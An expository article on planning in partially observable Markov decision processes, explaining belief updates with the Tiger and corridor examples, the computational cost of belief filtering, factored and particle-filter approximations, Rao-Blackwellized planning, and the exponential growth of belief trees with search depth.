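# Why planning over beliefs in POMDPs scales poorly, and what has been done about it

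## POMDPs, beliefs and the belief MDP

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that must choose a series of actions without seeing the true state of the world. Each action may change the state, partly by chance, and gives the agent a reward and an observation, which is a possibly misleading clue to the state. A POMDP can describe a robot navigating an office building with noisy sensors, or an engineer deciding when to overhaul a machine whose wear is not visible from outside. The standard way to plan in a POMDP is to replace the hidden state with a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states, and to choose each action according to the current belief. This gives optimal behaviour in principle, but the exact computation is impractical for all but small problems, and researchers have spent decades looking for ways to reduce it.

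The POMDP model came out of control theory and operations research. Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, credits Drake with the first explicit POMDP and Sondik, whose thesis dates from 1971, with being the first to "address and resolve" the computational difficulties. Those difficulties were still unresolved when Monahan wrote. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, later presented the operations-research results to readers in artificial intelligence.

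### The model, and a tiger

A POMDP is an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) with the state hidden. In the notation of Ross, Pineau and colleagues (2014), in *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs*, it has six parts:

- S, the set of states. A state should capture everything about the present that matters to the decision.
- A, the set of actions.
- Z, the set of observations.
- T(s, a, s′), the transition function: the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′.
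- O(s′, a, z), the observation function: the probability of observing z when action a has led to state s′.
- R(s, a), the reward function: the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s.

In the basic model the three sets are finite, and |S|, |A| and |Z| are their sizes. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and the action. The agent knows all six parts of the model beforehand, but not which state it is in. It tries to maximise its expected total reward, either over a fixed number of steps, the horizon H, or over an unlimited future in which a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ is less than 1, which keeps the infinite sum finite. Discounting is equivalent to the process stopping with probability 1 − γ at each step.

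The usual small example is the Tiger problem, which Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (1994), adapted from an older puzzle. An agent stands before two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a prize, so there are two states, tiger-left and tiger-right. The agent can open the left door, open the right door, or listen. The reward is +10 for opening the door with the prize, −100 for opening the door with the tiger, and −1 for listening. Listening leaves the tiger where it is and produces one of two observations, a growl from the left or from the right. The growl comes from the correct side 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger placed at random.

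Simple ways of handling the hidden state do badly even here. Suppose the agent reacts only to its latest observation, and opens the right door whenever it has just heard a growl on the left. It is correct 85% of the time, but its average reward is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. Remembering only the most probable state does not help either, because the agent also needs to know how sure it is. The most probable state is tiger-left after either one or two growls on the left, but the agent should listen again after one and open the right door after two.

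### Updating a belief

The agent's history is the sequence of actions it has taken and observations it has received. Its belief b gives each state s the probability b(s) that the world is now in s, given that history and the belief it started with. After action a and observation z, Bayes' rule turns b into a new belief b′:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, z) · Σ_s T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(z | b, a)

The sum predicts the probability of s′ by adding up the chance of having moved there from each possible previous state. The factor O(s′, a, z) then weights this prediction by how likely z is after taking a and reaching s′. The denominator is the overall probability of observing z after taking a in belief b, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. This update is written b′ = τ(b, a, z) and is also called filtering.

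In Tiger, listening does not move anything, so the prediction step leaves the belief unchanged and only the weighting matters. Start with a probability of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left, and let the agent hear a growl on the left. The new probability is

0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85.

A second growl on the same side gives

0.85 × 0.85 / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) ≈ 0.97.

Had the second growl come from the right, the two would have cancelled and the belief would have returned to 0.5.

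A corridor example from Kaelbling and colleagues illustrates the prediction step. Four cells lie in a row, and the third from the west is a goal that the agent recognises on arrival. The other three look alike. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. An agent equally likely to be in any of the three ordinary cells goes east and does not see the goal. Its belief over the cells, from west to east, becomes 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. It goes east again, still without seeing the goal, and the belief becomes 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. Most of the probability is now on the easternmost cell, though the agent has observed only that it is not at the goal.

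### Why the belief is enough

A history grows with every step, but a belief always consists of |S| numbers. An agent can replace its history with a belief without losing any information that matters to its decisions. The chances of future rewards and observations depend on the past only through the present state, so the agent's probabilities for that state are enough to forecast the results of any plan. The agent can also update its belief using only the previous belief, the last action and the last observation. If two histories lead to the same belief, every plan therefore has the same prospects after both. In Tiger, a single growl on the left and the sequence left, right, left both lead to a probability of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left, and remembering which occurred would not help the agent. Statisticians call a summary with this property a sufficient statistic.

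Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, is usually cited for the result that beliefs follow a Markov process. Smallwood and Sondik (1973), in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, used this result to build a planning method in which the best attainable payoff depends only on the current state probabilities. The argument assumes that the model is correct. If the growls were right only 65% of the time, an agent that assumed 85% would compute a belief of 0.97 after two growls and be overconfident.

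A POMDP can be recast as a fully observed decision process, called the belief MDP, whose states are beliefs. This works because beliefs follow a Markov process and the agent always knows its own belief. The belief MDP has the same actions as the POMDP, and its reward is the average of the original reward over the belief, R(b, a) = Σ_s b(s) R(s, a). Taking action a from belief b produces observation z with probability Pr(z | b, a) and leads to the belief τ(b, a, z), so each action has at most |Z| possible next beliefs. An optimal policy for the belief MDP is also optimal for the original POMDP, provided the agent updates its belief correctly.

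Cassandra and colleagues argue that the agent cannot earn more reward by choosing to believe that it is in a good state, though the reward function may at first seem to allow this. The update rule determines the agent's beliefs, and under a correct model they match the real frequencies.

Let V(b) be the highest expected discounted reward obtainable from belief b. It satisfies the Bellman equation

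V(b) = max_a [ R(b, a) + γ Σ_z Pr(z | b, a) V(τ(b, a, z)) ].

Inside the brackets, R(b, a) is the reward the agent expects from its next action. The sum is the expected value of the belief that follows, with the value of the belief each observation would produce weighted by the probability of that observation. The factor γ discounts this sum because it lies one step ahead. The maximum selects the action with the highest total. Because the agent chooses again after every observation, V accounts for plans that branch on what the agent learns.

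### What listening is worth

At the belief 0.5, opening either door has an expected reward of (10 − 100)/2 = −45. Listening has a reward of −1, and by symmetry both growls lead to beliefs of equal value. In the Bellman equation, opening is therefore worth −45 + γV(0.5) and listening is worth −1 + γV(0.85). The gain from listening depends on how much more the sharper belief 0.85 is worth than 0.5, and the table shows where that difference comes from.

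| Growls on the left minus growls on the right | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward for opening the right door |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 |

With one step left, opening a door beats listening only when the agent is more than 90% sure where the tiger is, and one growl is not enough. An agent that starts at 0.5 with two steps left should therefore listen twice, which loses 2 points but is better than any alternative. With three steps left, it should listen twice, then open the door opposite the growls if they agree (probability 0.745) and listen once more if they don't. Without discounting, this plan is worth about +2.7.

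Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best policy over an unlimited horizon is to listen until the agent has heard two more growls from one side than the other, and then to open the door on the other side. This takes about 2.7 listens on average, so the agent nets an average of roughly 4 points per door opened. When they made the growls correct only 65% of the time, the required lead rose from two growls to five.

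Planning over states alone ignores the value of gathering information. If Tiger is solved as an MDP in which the agent sees where the tiger is, the best policy opens the safe door at every step, because listening only loses a point. The QMDP method applies this kind of solution under uncertainty by averaging the MDP's action values over the belief and taking the action with the highest average. This amounts to assuming that all uncertainty will vanish after the next step. Cassandra and colleagues point out that QMDP never takes an action in order to gain information.

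The defect doesn't show in Tiger, because the QMDP agent does listen when its belief is 0.5. It listens only because that loses 1 point, while opening a door loses 45 on average. If the agent had a fourth action, standing still, that gave zero reward and no information, QMDP would prefer it to listening. The belief would stay at 0.5, and the agent would stand in front of the doors forever. An agent that planned over beliefs would still listen and gain its 4 points a round, unless it discounted the future very steeply.

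### From a table to a continuum

The belief MDP gives the right answers but is hard to solve. For a finite MDP, value iteration works well. It starts with a value of zero for every state, then sweeps through the states repeatedly, recomputing each state's value from the values of its possible successors. One sweep takes on the order of |S|²|A| operations. According to Kaelbling and colleagues, the number of sweeps needed to reach an optimal policy is polynomial in |S|, |A|, the size of the largest reward and 1/(1 − γ). The resulting policy fits in a table with one action per state.

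The same procedure for a belief MDP would have to go through every belief, and there are infinitely many, so no table can list a value for each. In Tiger, the beliefs fill the line from 0 to 1. With three states they fill a triangle, and with a thousand states a region of 999 dimensions. For a finite horizon, Smallwood and Sondik represented the value function by a finite list of vectors, now called α-vectors, but the list can become enormous.

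Planning can be done offline or online. Offline planning computes a policy covering every belief before the agent acts. The agent can then act quickly, but planning often took more than an hour on the large problems that Ross and colleagues considered, and a small change in the model means planning again. Online planning searches forward from the current belief before each action and takes the action that looks best. It plans only from beliefs that actually arise, but each search must finish in the time available between actions. The two methods combine well because a rough offline solution can estimate the value of the beliefs where an online search stops.

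Planning over beliefs scales poorly for two reasons. The first is the curse of dimensionality: beliefs occupy a space of |S| − 1 dimensions, so covering it evenly takes a number of points exponential in |S|. The second is that the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the horizon, which *Point-based value iteration* (Pineau, Gordon and Thrun, 2003) named the curse of history. Either problem can occur without the other, since a problem with few states may still have an unmanageable number of histories, and one with very many states may have few histories that matter.

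The computation needed for one belief update is also separate from the number of updates a planner has to make. An agent that only tracks where it is makes one update per step. An agent that plans ahead must work out the beliefs that would follow from actions it may never take and observations it may never receive. *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (Pineau, Gordon and Thrun, 2011) reports that robots could already update beliefs over a million states in real time, while exact planning appeared infeasible beyond a few dozen states.

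## What one belief update costs

In the belief update, prediction takes far more computation than correction. Prediction computes the sum Σ_s T(s, a, s′) b(s) from the update rule, which has |S| terms, for each of the |S| possible next states, so it takes about |S|² operations for each action. Correction weights the prediction by the observation's likelihood and rescales it, which takes about |S| operations for each observation. The rescaling also computes Pr(z | b, a), so the planner doesn't have to compute it separately.

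Prediction takes much less computation when transitions are sparse, meaning that each state can lead to only a few others. With k successors per state, it takes about k|S| operations. Kurniawati, in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics*, gives the example of a robot on a d × d grid. The belief is a list of d² numbers, and the transition function, written out in full, is a d² × d² matrix for each of the four directions. Nearly all the entries are zero, because a robot that tries to go north can end up in only three cells.

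A planner has to update the belief for every action and every observation, but the prediction does not depend on the observation, so it can predict once per action and reuse the result for all |Z| corrections. Computing every belief one step away from b, which is called expanding b, then takes about

|A| (|S|² + |Z||S|)

operations, or |A| (k|S| + |Z||S|) if transitions are sparse. A planner that repeats the prediction for each observation does about |A||Z||S|² operations instead.

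Suppose a robot moves on a grid of 100 × 100 cells, which gives 10,000 states, with four actions and ten possible observations. Its motors are imprecise, so a move can end in any of ten cells. The table compares this problem with one of the same size in which every state can lead to every other.

| Operations | Dense transitions | Ten successors per state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction for one action | 100,000,000 | 100,000 |
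| Correction for one observation | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| One update while acting | 100,010,000 | 110,000 |
| Expanding one belief | 400,400,000 | 800,000 |

At a billion operations a second, expanding one belief takes 0.4 seconds in the dense problem and under a millisecond in the sparse one. Prediction takes nearly all of this time in the dense problem. In the sparse problem, the corrections take half of it, and they would take most of it with more than ten observations.

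A planner can avoid some of this work by sampling. It draws a state from the belief, then a successor of that state, then an observation, looking up each in a table of cumulative probabilities. According to Ross and colleagues, drawing an observation this way takes time on the order of log |S| + log |Z|, while computing the exact probability of one takes on the order of |S|². The sampled frequencies only estimate the observation probabilities, though, and the planner still needs some form of belief to continue from after each observation.

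### A million states

Updating a belief over a million states with ten successors each takes about 11 million operations, or roughly a hundredth of a second. This fits Pineau and colleagues' report that robots could track beliefs of this size in real time. The update is this fast only because the transitions are sparse. With dense transitions, it would take a trillion operations and more than a quarter of an hour. Pineau and colleagues attribute the failure of exact planning beyond a few dozen states to the complexity of optimal policies, and not directly to the number of states. They assume that the agent can compute its belief accurately, and they work only on the planning.

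In this example, a single belief update is fast, and planning is slow because it repeats the update so many times. With a million states, four actions and ten observations, expanding one belief takes 80 million operations, or 0.08 seconds. A complete search three steps deep expands 1,641 beliefs and takes over two minutes. Each further step multiplies the number of beliefs by 40, so even an update ten times faster would not allow a search one step deeper in the same time.

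The update itself is the bottleneck when transitions are dense and there are many thousands of states, or when there are too many states for the agent to store one number for each. The second case is common because a state usually consists of many variables.

### States made of many variables

A factored state assigns a value to each of several state variables. A machine with 20 parts, each either sound or faulty, has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states, which a computer can handle. With 100 parts there are about 10³⁰ states, and no computer could store a belief over them as a list.

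The model of such a machine can still be small. A dynamic Bayesian network describes a transition by giving, for each variable, the few variables that directly influence its next value. If each of 100 binary variables depends on three others, the network needs eight probabilities per variable, or 800 for each action. The belief would also be compact if the variables were independent under it, because 100 probabilities would then describe it completely.

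Independence does not last. Suppose a pump feeds two tanks. The pump works with probability 0.5, and the tank levels are at first independent of the pump and of each other. After one step, each tank is full with probability 0.9 if the pump works and 0.1 if it doesn't. Each tank alone is then full with probability 0.5, but both are full with probability 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41, rather than the 0.25 that independence would give. Finding one tank empty is now evidence about the pump, and so about the other tank.

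Observations can also make independent variables dependent. Suppose two parts are each faulty with probability 0.1, independently, and an alarm sounds exactly when at least one is faulty. Once the alarm has sounded, each part is faulty with probability 0.1/0.19 ≈ 0.53. If the agent then inspects the first part and finds that it works, the second must be faulty.

Boyen and Koller (1998), in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, show how quickly variables become correlated in a small network with few connections. The variables start out independent, but by the third time step no independence remains among them, even conditionally. With one observed variable added, this takes only two steps. They conclude that unless a process splits into parts that never interact, its exact belief soon becomes fully correlated, and then no factored form can represent it exactly.

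### Projecting back to independent clusters

Boyen and Koller's remedy is to force the independence back after every step. The designer divides the state variables into clusters, and the agent stores a separate belief for each cluster. An update then goes as follows:

1. Treat the clusters as independent, so that the product of their beliefs is the belief over the whole state.
2. Apply the transition model and condition on the new observation, taking account of the correlations that arise within this step.
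3. Compute the new belief for each cluster on its own, and discard the correlations between clusters.

Standard algorithms for Bayesian networks can carry out the second step without listing all the states if the connections are not too dense. Splitting ten binary variables into two clusters of five reduces storage from 1,024 numbers to 2 × 32 = 64.

An error made at every step could accumulate. Boyen and Koller measure the error by relative entropy, D(b ‖ b̂) = Σ_s b(s) ln(b(s)/b̂(s)), where b is the exact belief and b̂ the approximate one. This error is zero when the two agree. For the two tanks, replacing the true joint distribution with the independent one gives an error of about 0.22.

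Their main theorem is that random transitions shrink this error. Take any two states and compare the distributions over their successors. The mixing rate, written μ here, is the smallest overlap between two such distributions:

μ = min over s₁, s₂ of Σ_s′ min(T(s₁, a, s′), T(s₂, a, s′))

Whatever the two starting states, at least a share μ of the probability goes to the same places, and that share retains no trace of where it came from. The theorem states that one transition multiplies the relative entropy between two beliefs by at most 1 − μ. Conditioning both on the same observation does not increase it on average. If each projection adds an error of at most ε, the expected error at any time is therefore at most

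ε + (1 − μ)ε + (1 − μ)²ε + … = ε/μ.

A binary variable that flips with probability 0.1 at each step has μ = 0.2, so its expected error is at most five times the error that one projection adds. This expectation is over observation sequences, so the error may be large after a very improbable sequence, but later transitions shrink it.

The theorem is almost useless when applied to a whole factored state at once. For 100 such variables, all independent, μ is at most 0.4⁵⁰, or about 10⁻²⁰. Boyen and Koller recover a good rate by using the independence of the clusters in the approximate belief. If the clusters also evolve independently, the rate for the whole state is that of the slowest cluster. If each cluster depends on at most r clusters and influences at most q, the rate is at least (μ/r)^q, where μ is now the smallest rate of any cluster. A cluster that influences many others therefore weakens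 the guarantee severely.

They tested the method on two networks. One, for monitoring freeway traffic, has ten variables in two weakly connected groups of five. With those groups as clusters, an update took 0.11 seconds instead of 1.72. The error averaged 0.0007 over a typical run, peaked at 0.065 and did not grow. The other network models a water purification plant. Using three clusters reduced its update time from 6.02 seconds to 0.19, with an average error of 0.006 over 3,000 steps. The choice of clusters mattered a great deal in a comparison on the traffic network.

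| Cluster sizes | How chosen | Average error | Speedup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5, 5 | The two weakly connected groups | 0.0006 | 15-fold |
| 3, 2, 4, 1 | Each group divided again | 0.015 | 20-fold |
| 3, 3, 4 | Without regard to the connections | 0.13 | 20-fold |

Overlapping clusters did better still. In the water network they reduced the average error to 0.0015 and kept a 13-fold speedup.

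The measured errors are far smaller than the theorem's bound. For the best clustering of the traffic network, the guaranteed rate of contraction is 4 × 10⁻⁸, which allows a total error 25 million times what one projection adds. The theory helped predict which clusterings would do well, but the evidence that the errors are small comes from the runs. The theorem also gives no bound when part of the state never changes. In Tiger, listening doesn't move the tiger, so the overlap between the two states is zero and the transition doesn't shrink the error.

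The projection may also discard the correlations that a planner's decision depends on. In the alarm example, an agent that treats the two parts as separate clusters gives a probability of 0.22 to both being sound, which the alarm has just ruled out. After finding the first part sound, it still gives the second only a 0.53 probability of being faulty, when it should be certain. Boyen and Koller bound the error in the belief but not the reward lost by acting on it, and they mention POMDP policies only as a speculative application. A year later, McAllester and Singh used the factoring inside an online planner, as Ross and colleagues describe.

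### Particle filters

A particle filter represents the belief by a set of N sampled states, called particles. The share of particles in a state stands for that state's probability. In the simplest version, the bootstrap filter, one update works like this:

1. For each particle s, sample a next state s′ from T(s, a, ·).
2. Give the new particle a weight equal to O(s′, a, z), the probability of the actual observation in that state.
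3. Divide the weights by their sum.
4. Draw N particles from the set, with replacement, in proportion to their weights.

In Tiger, 1,000 particles might start with 500 on each side. After a growl on the left, the tiger-left particles have weights of 0.85 and the others 0.15, and the new set contains about 850 with the tiger on the left. An update with N particles takes N simulated transitions and N weights, however many states there are. The filter never lists the states, so it also works when they are continuous. Planners that search by simulation, such as POMCP, can use the particles directly because they need only sampled states to start from.

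The last step can permanently eliminate possible states. Suppose the agent in Tiger keeps listening until it has heard four more growls on the left than on the right. The exact probability that the tiger is on the right is then about 0.001, so a set of 1,000 particles contains one such particle on average, and often none. If there are none, later growls on the right can't restore one, because resampling only copies existing particles and listening never moves the tiger. An exact belief would recover after a few growls on the right. In larger problems, the agent may also receive an observation that is impossible in every state it has kept. All the weights are then zero, and the filter can't produce a new belief.

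The weights can also become very unequal, which is known as degeneracy. It is commonly measured by the effective sample size, 1/Σ wᵢ², where the wᵢ are the normalised weights. This equals N when all the weights are the same and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. Many filters resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold. Snyder, in *Particle filters, the “optimal” proposal and high-dimensional systems*, notes that resampling cannot repair bad weights, because it draws from the distribution they define.

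### How many particles high dimensions need

Suppose an agent faces a hundred Tiger problems side by side, and one listen produces a growl from each, correct 85% of the time. The agent starts with no idea where any of the tigers are. In a particle filter, each particle is a guess about all hundred positions. A random guess agrees with about 50 of the growls, while the true arrangement agrees with about 85. The chance that a random guess agrees with 85 or more is about one in four trillion. With a million particles, the best would agree with 73 or 74 growls, and since each extra agreement multiplies a particle's weight by 0.85/0.15 ≈ 5.7, a handful of poor guesses would hold most of the weight. The exact belief is still trivial to compute here, because the tigers remain independent and a hundred two-state updates are enough.

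*Obstacles to High-Dimensional Particle Filtering* (Snyder, Bengtsson and colleagues, 2008) reports the same problem in a setting taken from weather forecasting. Its simplest example has a state of 200 independent Gaussian components, each observed separately with independent Gaussian error. Simulations indicate that a particle filter needs at least 10¹¹ particles for this example, and that the number required grows exponentially with the number of components.

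Snyder later illustrated the collapse with 1,000 runs of a single update, each using 1,000 particles. As the dimension rose from 10 to 40 to 160, one particle received nearly all the weight more and more often. At dimension 160, this happened in more than 400 runs.

The variance of the log likelihood is a better measure of difficulty than the number of dimensions. According to Snyder, Bengtsson and colleagues, the number of particles needed grows exponentially with this variance, which measures how much log O(s′, a, z) varies from one particle to another. Vague sensors, or sensors that respond to only a few variables, keep it low even if the state has thousands of variables. Bickel, Li and Bengtsson (2008), in *Sharp failure rates for the bootstrap particle filter in high dimensions*, proved a corresponding result for Gaussian problems. They define an effective dimension by adding up, over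 independent directions, the ratio of the uncertainty before the observation to the noise in the observation. The weights do not collapse if this sum stays bounded as variables are added, but if it grows without limit, the largest weight tends to 1 unless the number of particles grows exponentially. A more precise sensor therefore increases the number of particles the bootstrap filter needs, even though it makes the exact belief sharper.

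One improvement is to use the new observation when sampling the next state, not only when weighting it. The best-known version is called the "optimal proposal". If each component of the state starts with variance 1, and the random motion and sensor noise each have variance 1, Snyder's formulas give a log-weight variance of 8 per dimension for the bootstrap filter and 0.875 for the optimal proposal. The number of particles needed then grows far more slowly with dimension, but still exponentially. Slivinski and Snyder, in *Exploring Practical Estimates of the Ensemble Size Necessary for Particle Filters*, add that this proposal sets a bound on what other filters of the same weighted, sequential kind can achieve. Surace, Kutschireiter and Pfister (2017), in *How to Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality*, compare weighted particle filters with ones that use no weights.

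Factored particle filtering, which Ng, Peshkin and Pfeffer introduced in 2002, combines particles with clusters by approximating the belief over each cluster with its own samples. According to *Exploiting Causality for Selective Belief Filtering in Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (2014), it addresses both the particle filter's need for many samples and the Boyen–Koller method's need for small clusters.

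### Sampling some variables and computing the rest

The filter fails on the hundred Tiger problems because it samples quantities it could have calculated. Rao-Blackwellization avoids this by sampling only the variables that have no convenient formula. *Rao-Blackwellised Particle Filtering for Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (Doucet, de Freitas and colleagues, 2000) applied the idea to filtering. Each particle contains sampled values for some variables and an exact distribution over the others given those values. The method is named after a theorem in statistics, which guarantees that replacing a sampled quantity with its conditional average never increases the variance of an estimate.

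Robot mapping is the standard example. When a robot knows neither its own position nor those of the landmarks around it, its estimates of all these positions are correlated. If it knew its own path, however, its errors about different landmarks would be independent, and it could track each landmark with a separate small filter. Each particle therefore represents a possible path and has its own map.

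Lee, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs*, used this structure for planning. In their simulated task, a robot searches a building for victims while it maps the rooms and works out where it is. Each particle holds a sampled path for the robot and, for every landmark, a Gaussian distribution over its position and a single probability that a victim is there. An update has these steps:

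1. Sample a new position for the robot, using both the action and the new measurements.
2. Update the Gaussian and the victim probability of each observed landmark by formula.
3. Weight the particle by the probability of the observation, averaged over the landmark distributions instead of evaluated at one sampled map.
4. Normalise the weights, and resample if the effective sample size is too low.

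The Gaussian updates are inexact because the robot's sensor responds nonlinearly to position, and the method replaces that response with a straight-line approximation.

Ten of these particles estimated the positions of the robot and landmarks with less error than 10,000 ordinary ones, and about 50 were enough to nearly match the best accuracy the method reached. Each particle takes longer to update because it carries a filter for every landmark, but so many fewer are needed that the whole update takes less time.

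Lee and colleagues then tested whether a better belief was enough to improve plans. They compared three versions of POMCPOW, a variant of POMCP for continuous observations. The first used 10,000 ordinary particles. The second used 50 Rao-Blackwellized particles and drew one random map from the chosen particle whenever the search simulated an action. The third used the same 50 particles but averaged the reward over possible maps. For a victim present with probability p, the average reward is (1 − p)R(0) + pR(1), where R(1) and R(0) are the rewards with and without the victim there. For landmark positions, the planner evaluates the reward at a few chosen points and takes a weighted sum.

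The third version did best for a given amount of computing time. With 100 search iterations and the coarsest set of points, it earned about as much reward as the first version did with 1,500 iterations. The second version earned only marginally more than that with 500 iterations, so a better belief was not enough by itself. The filter reduces the number of particles needed, and averaging inside the search reduces the number of simulations needed by making the value estimates less variable.

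The search also updates the landmark distributions with an average observation instead of a sampled one, and the comparison does not measure what this loses. For a Gaussian the loss is small, because a measurement narrows the distribution by the same amount whatever the reading. Averaging loses more in a scan for a victim, which is useful because its two possible answers lead to different actions, and an average observation corresponds to neither answer.

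The method also requires that part of the belief can be averaged with a formula once the rest has been sampled. Lee and colleagues assume that the robot always knows which landmark it is measuring, and they chose their model of victim detection so that the averages would have a formula. They describe Rao-Blackwellization as essential for planning in high-dimensional problems with this structure, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one simulated task. Many robots instead use maps made of small cells, each either occupied or free. Updating the probability of one cell is easy, but a laser reading depends on all the cells along the beam's path. If a beam crosses 20 uncertain cells, those cells have 2²⁰ possible configurations, about a million, and the planner would have to average over all of them for every beam it simulates. Sampling each cell independently is fast, but it produces checkerboard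 maps unlike real buildings, and a robot that plans with them can respond to obstacles and gaps that do not exist.

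## How the number of beliefs grows with the horizon

The beliefs an agent may have to consider when it plans ahead form a belief tree, with the current belief at the root. Each belief has a branch for each of the |A| actions, each action has a branch for each of the |Z| observations, and each observation leads to a new belief. The first level below the root therefore contains |A||Z| beliefs, and level D contains (|A||Z|)^D.

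Tiger has three actions and two observations. The agent hears a growl after every action, although the growl after opening a door tells it nothing. The tree has 6 beliefs at the first level, 36 at the second, 216 at the third and 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 at the tenth. Each path from the root to the bottom is one possible history, so this is also the number of histories ten steps long. The number of conditional plans, which fix an action for every history, grows even faster. More observations make the growth much steeper. According to *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014), a multiagent version of Tiger has 18 possible beliefs after one step, 324 after two and more than 100,000 after four.

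A full lookahead builds this tree down to some depth D, puts an estimated value on each belief at the bottom, and works back to the root with the Bellman equation. Ross and colleagues give the cost as

O((|A||Z|)^D |S|²),

where |S|² is the cost of one belief update with dense transitions. Sparse transitions and reused predictions reduce the |S|² but do nothing about the exponent D.

The count (|A||Z|)^D is an upper limit, because an observation that cannot occur adds no branch. Ross and colleagues ran a nearly exhaustive search called RTBSS, which skips an action only when bounds on its value show that it cannot be the best. They aimed for a search depth that took about a second per action. In Tag, a robot chases a moving opponent around 29 cells. In RockSample, a rover drives around a grid and checks which rocks are worth sampling. FieldVisionRockSample gives the rover a reading of every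 rock after every action, so each additional rock doubles the number of possible observations.

| Problem | Actions × observations | Depth reached | Limit (\|A\|\|Z\|)^D | Beliefs in the tree, on average | Seconds per action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tag | 5 × 30 | 5 | 76 billion | 45,066 | 0.6 |
| RockSample, 8 rocks | 13 × 2 | 2 | 676 | 439 | 0.9 |
| FieldVisionRockSample, 5 rocks | 5 × 32 | 2 | 25,600 | 18,499 | 3.1 |
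| FieldVisionRockSample, 7 rocks | 5 × 128 | 1 | 640 | 516 | 0.3 |

The number of beliefs in Tag is far below its limit because only two observations are possible at each step after the first. In the other problems, the limit is a reasonable estimate of the number of beliefs, and the search could go only one or two steps ahead.

### How deep a search must go

Suppose that a search has no estimate for the beliefs at the bottom of the tree and counts everything after depth D as zero. Shift the rewards so that they run from 0 to R_max, which changes no decision in a task that goes on forever. The most an agent could ever earn is then R_max/(1 − γ), and the most it could earn after the first D steps is γ^D R_max/(1 − γ). The search can therefore miss up to a fraction γ^D of the maximum value. With γ = 0.95, reducing this to 1% takes

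D = ln 0.01 / ln 0.95 ≈ 90 steps,

and the Tiger tree has about 10⁷⁰ histories at that depth. With γ = 0.99 the search needs 459 steps.

Even a 1% error can be too large. Rewards in Tiger span 110 points, so the maximum value on the shifted scale is 2,200 and 1% of it is 22 points, while the best policy is worth only about 19 points from the belief 0.5. *Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) uses an absolute threshold instead. Its planner, POMCGS, ends each simulated run at the depth D where γ^D (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ) falls below a chosen ε. For Tiger with γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, that depth is 240. POMCGS can reach this depth because each simulated run follows a single path through the tree.

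A worst-case guarantee requires these depths, but good decisions may need far less. In Tiger, one step of lookahead is enough, even with the values of the final beliefs set to zero. The agent listens at beliefs of 0.5 and 0.85 and opens a door at 0.97, which is the best policy for an unlimited horizon. Depth matters when an action's benefit comes late. If a robot must make a detour of 15 steps to read a sign that tells it which of two distant rooms to enter, a search 10 steps deep includes only the penalties for the detour and none of the benefit of reading the sign.

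A planner that computes values for all beliefs can also stop once the values nearly stop changing. Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, state that if one more step of horizon changes no belief's value by more than ε, every value is within γε/(1 − γ) of its unlimited-horizon limit. With γ = 0.95, this bound is 19ε. A search from a single belief cannot use the bound because it does not compute how much the values of all other beliefs have changed.

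### Estimates at the leaves

A search can stop much earlier if it has a reasonable estimate of the values of the leaves, which are the beliefs at the bottom of the tree. Ross and colleagues cite a theorem that if this estimate is wrong by at most ε at any belief, the value computed at the root by a D-step lookahead is wrong by at most γ^D ε. This is because the search applies the Bellman equation once at each level. Averaging over observations and choosing the best action cannot increase the largest error, and the discount multiplies it by γ.

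With γ = 0.95, an estimate within 5% of the maximum value needs 32 levels of search to get within 1%. An estimate within 2% needs 14 levels, and one within 1.2% needs only four. Most of the accuracy therefore has to come from the estimate, which a shallow search then improves at the agent's current belief.

The theorem guarantees only that two levels of lookahead will remove about 10% of the error, but the measured gains were much larger. In RockSample with 8 rocks, an offline policy from point-based value iteration earned an average return of 5.93, while a two-step lookahead that used the same solution for its leaf values earned 19.45. When the leaf values came from a much cruder estimate, the value of repeating one action forever, lookahead raised the return from 7.35 to 10.30. One reason for such gains is that the agent only has to rank its actions correctly, which it can do even when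 all their values are wrong by similar amounts. The levels nearest the root also matter most. When Ross and colleagues ran several selective searches for 1,000 seconds, the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the value closed mostly in the first few seconds.

### Histories and distinct beliefs

A belief is a function of the history, so there cannot be more reachable beliefs than histories, as *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) notes. There can be far fewer, as in Tiger, where opening a door resets the belief to 0.5. The belief then depends only on how many more growls the agent has heard since then from the left than from the right. At depth 10 this difference can be any whole number from −10 to 10, so the 60 million histories lead to only 21 distinct beliefs.

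A planner that recognises when beliefs are equal can compute each belief's value just once. Level t of the merged Tiger tree has 2t + 1 beliefs, so levels 0 to 90 have 91² = 8,281 in total. An exact plan 90 steps deep therefore takes a fraction of a second, although the unmerged tree has 10⁷⁰ leaves.

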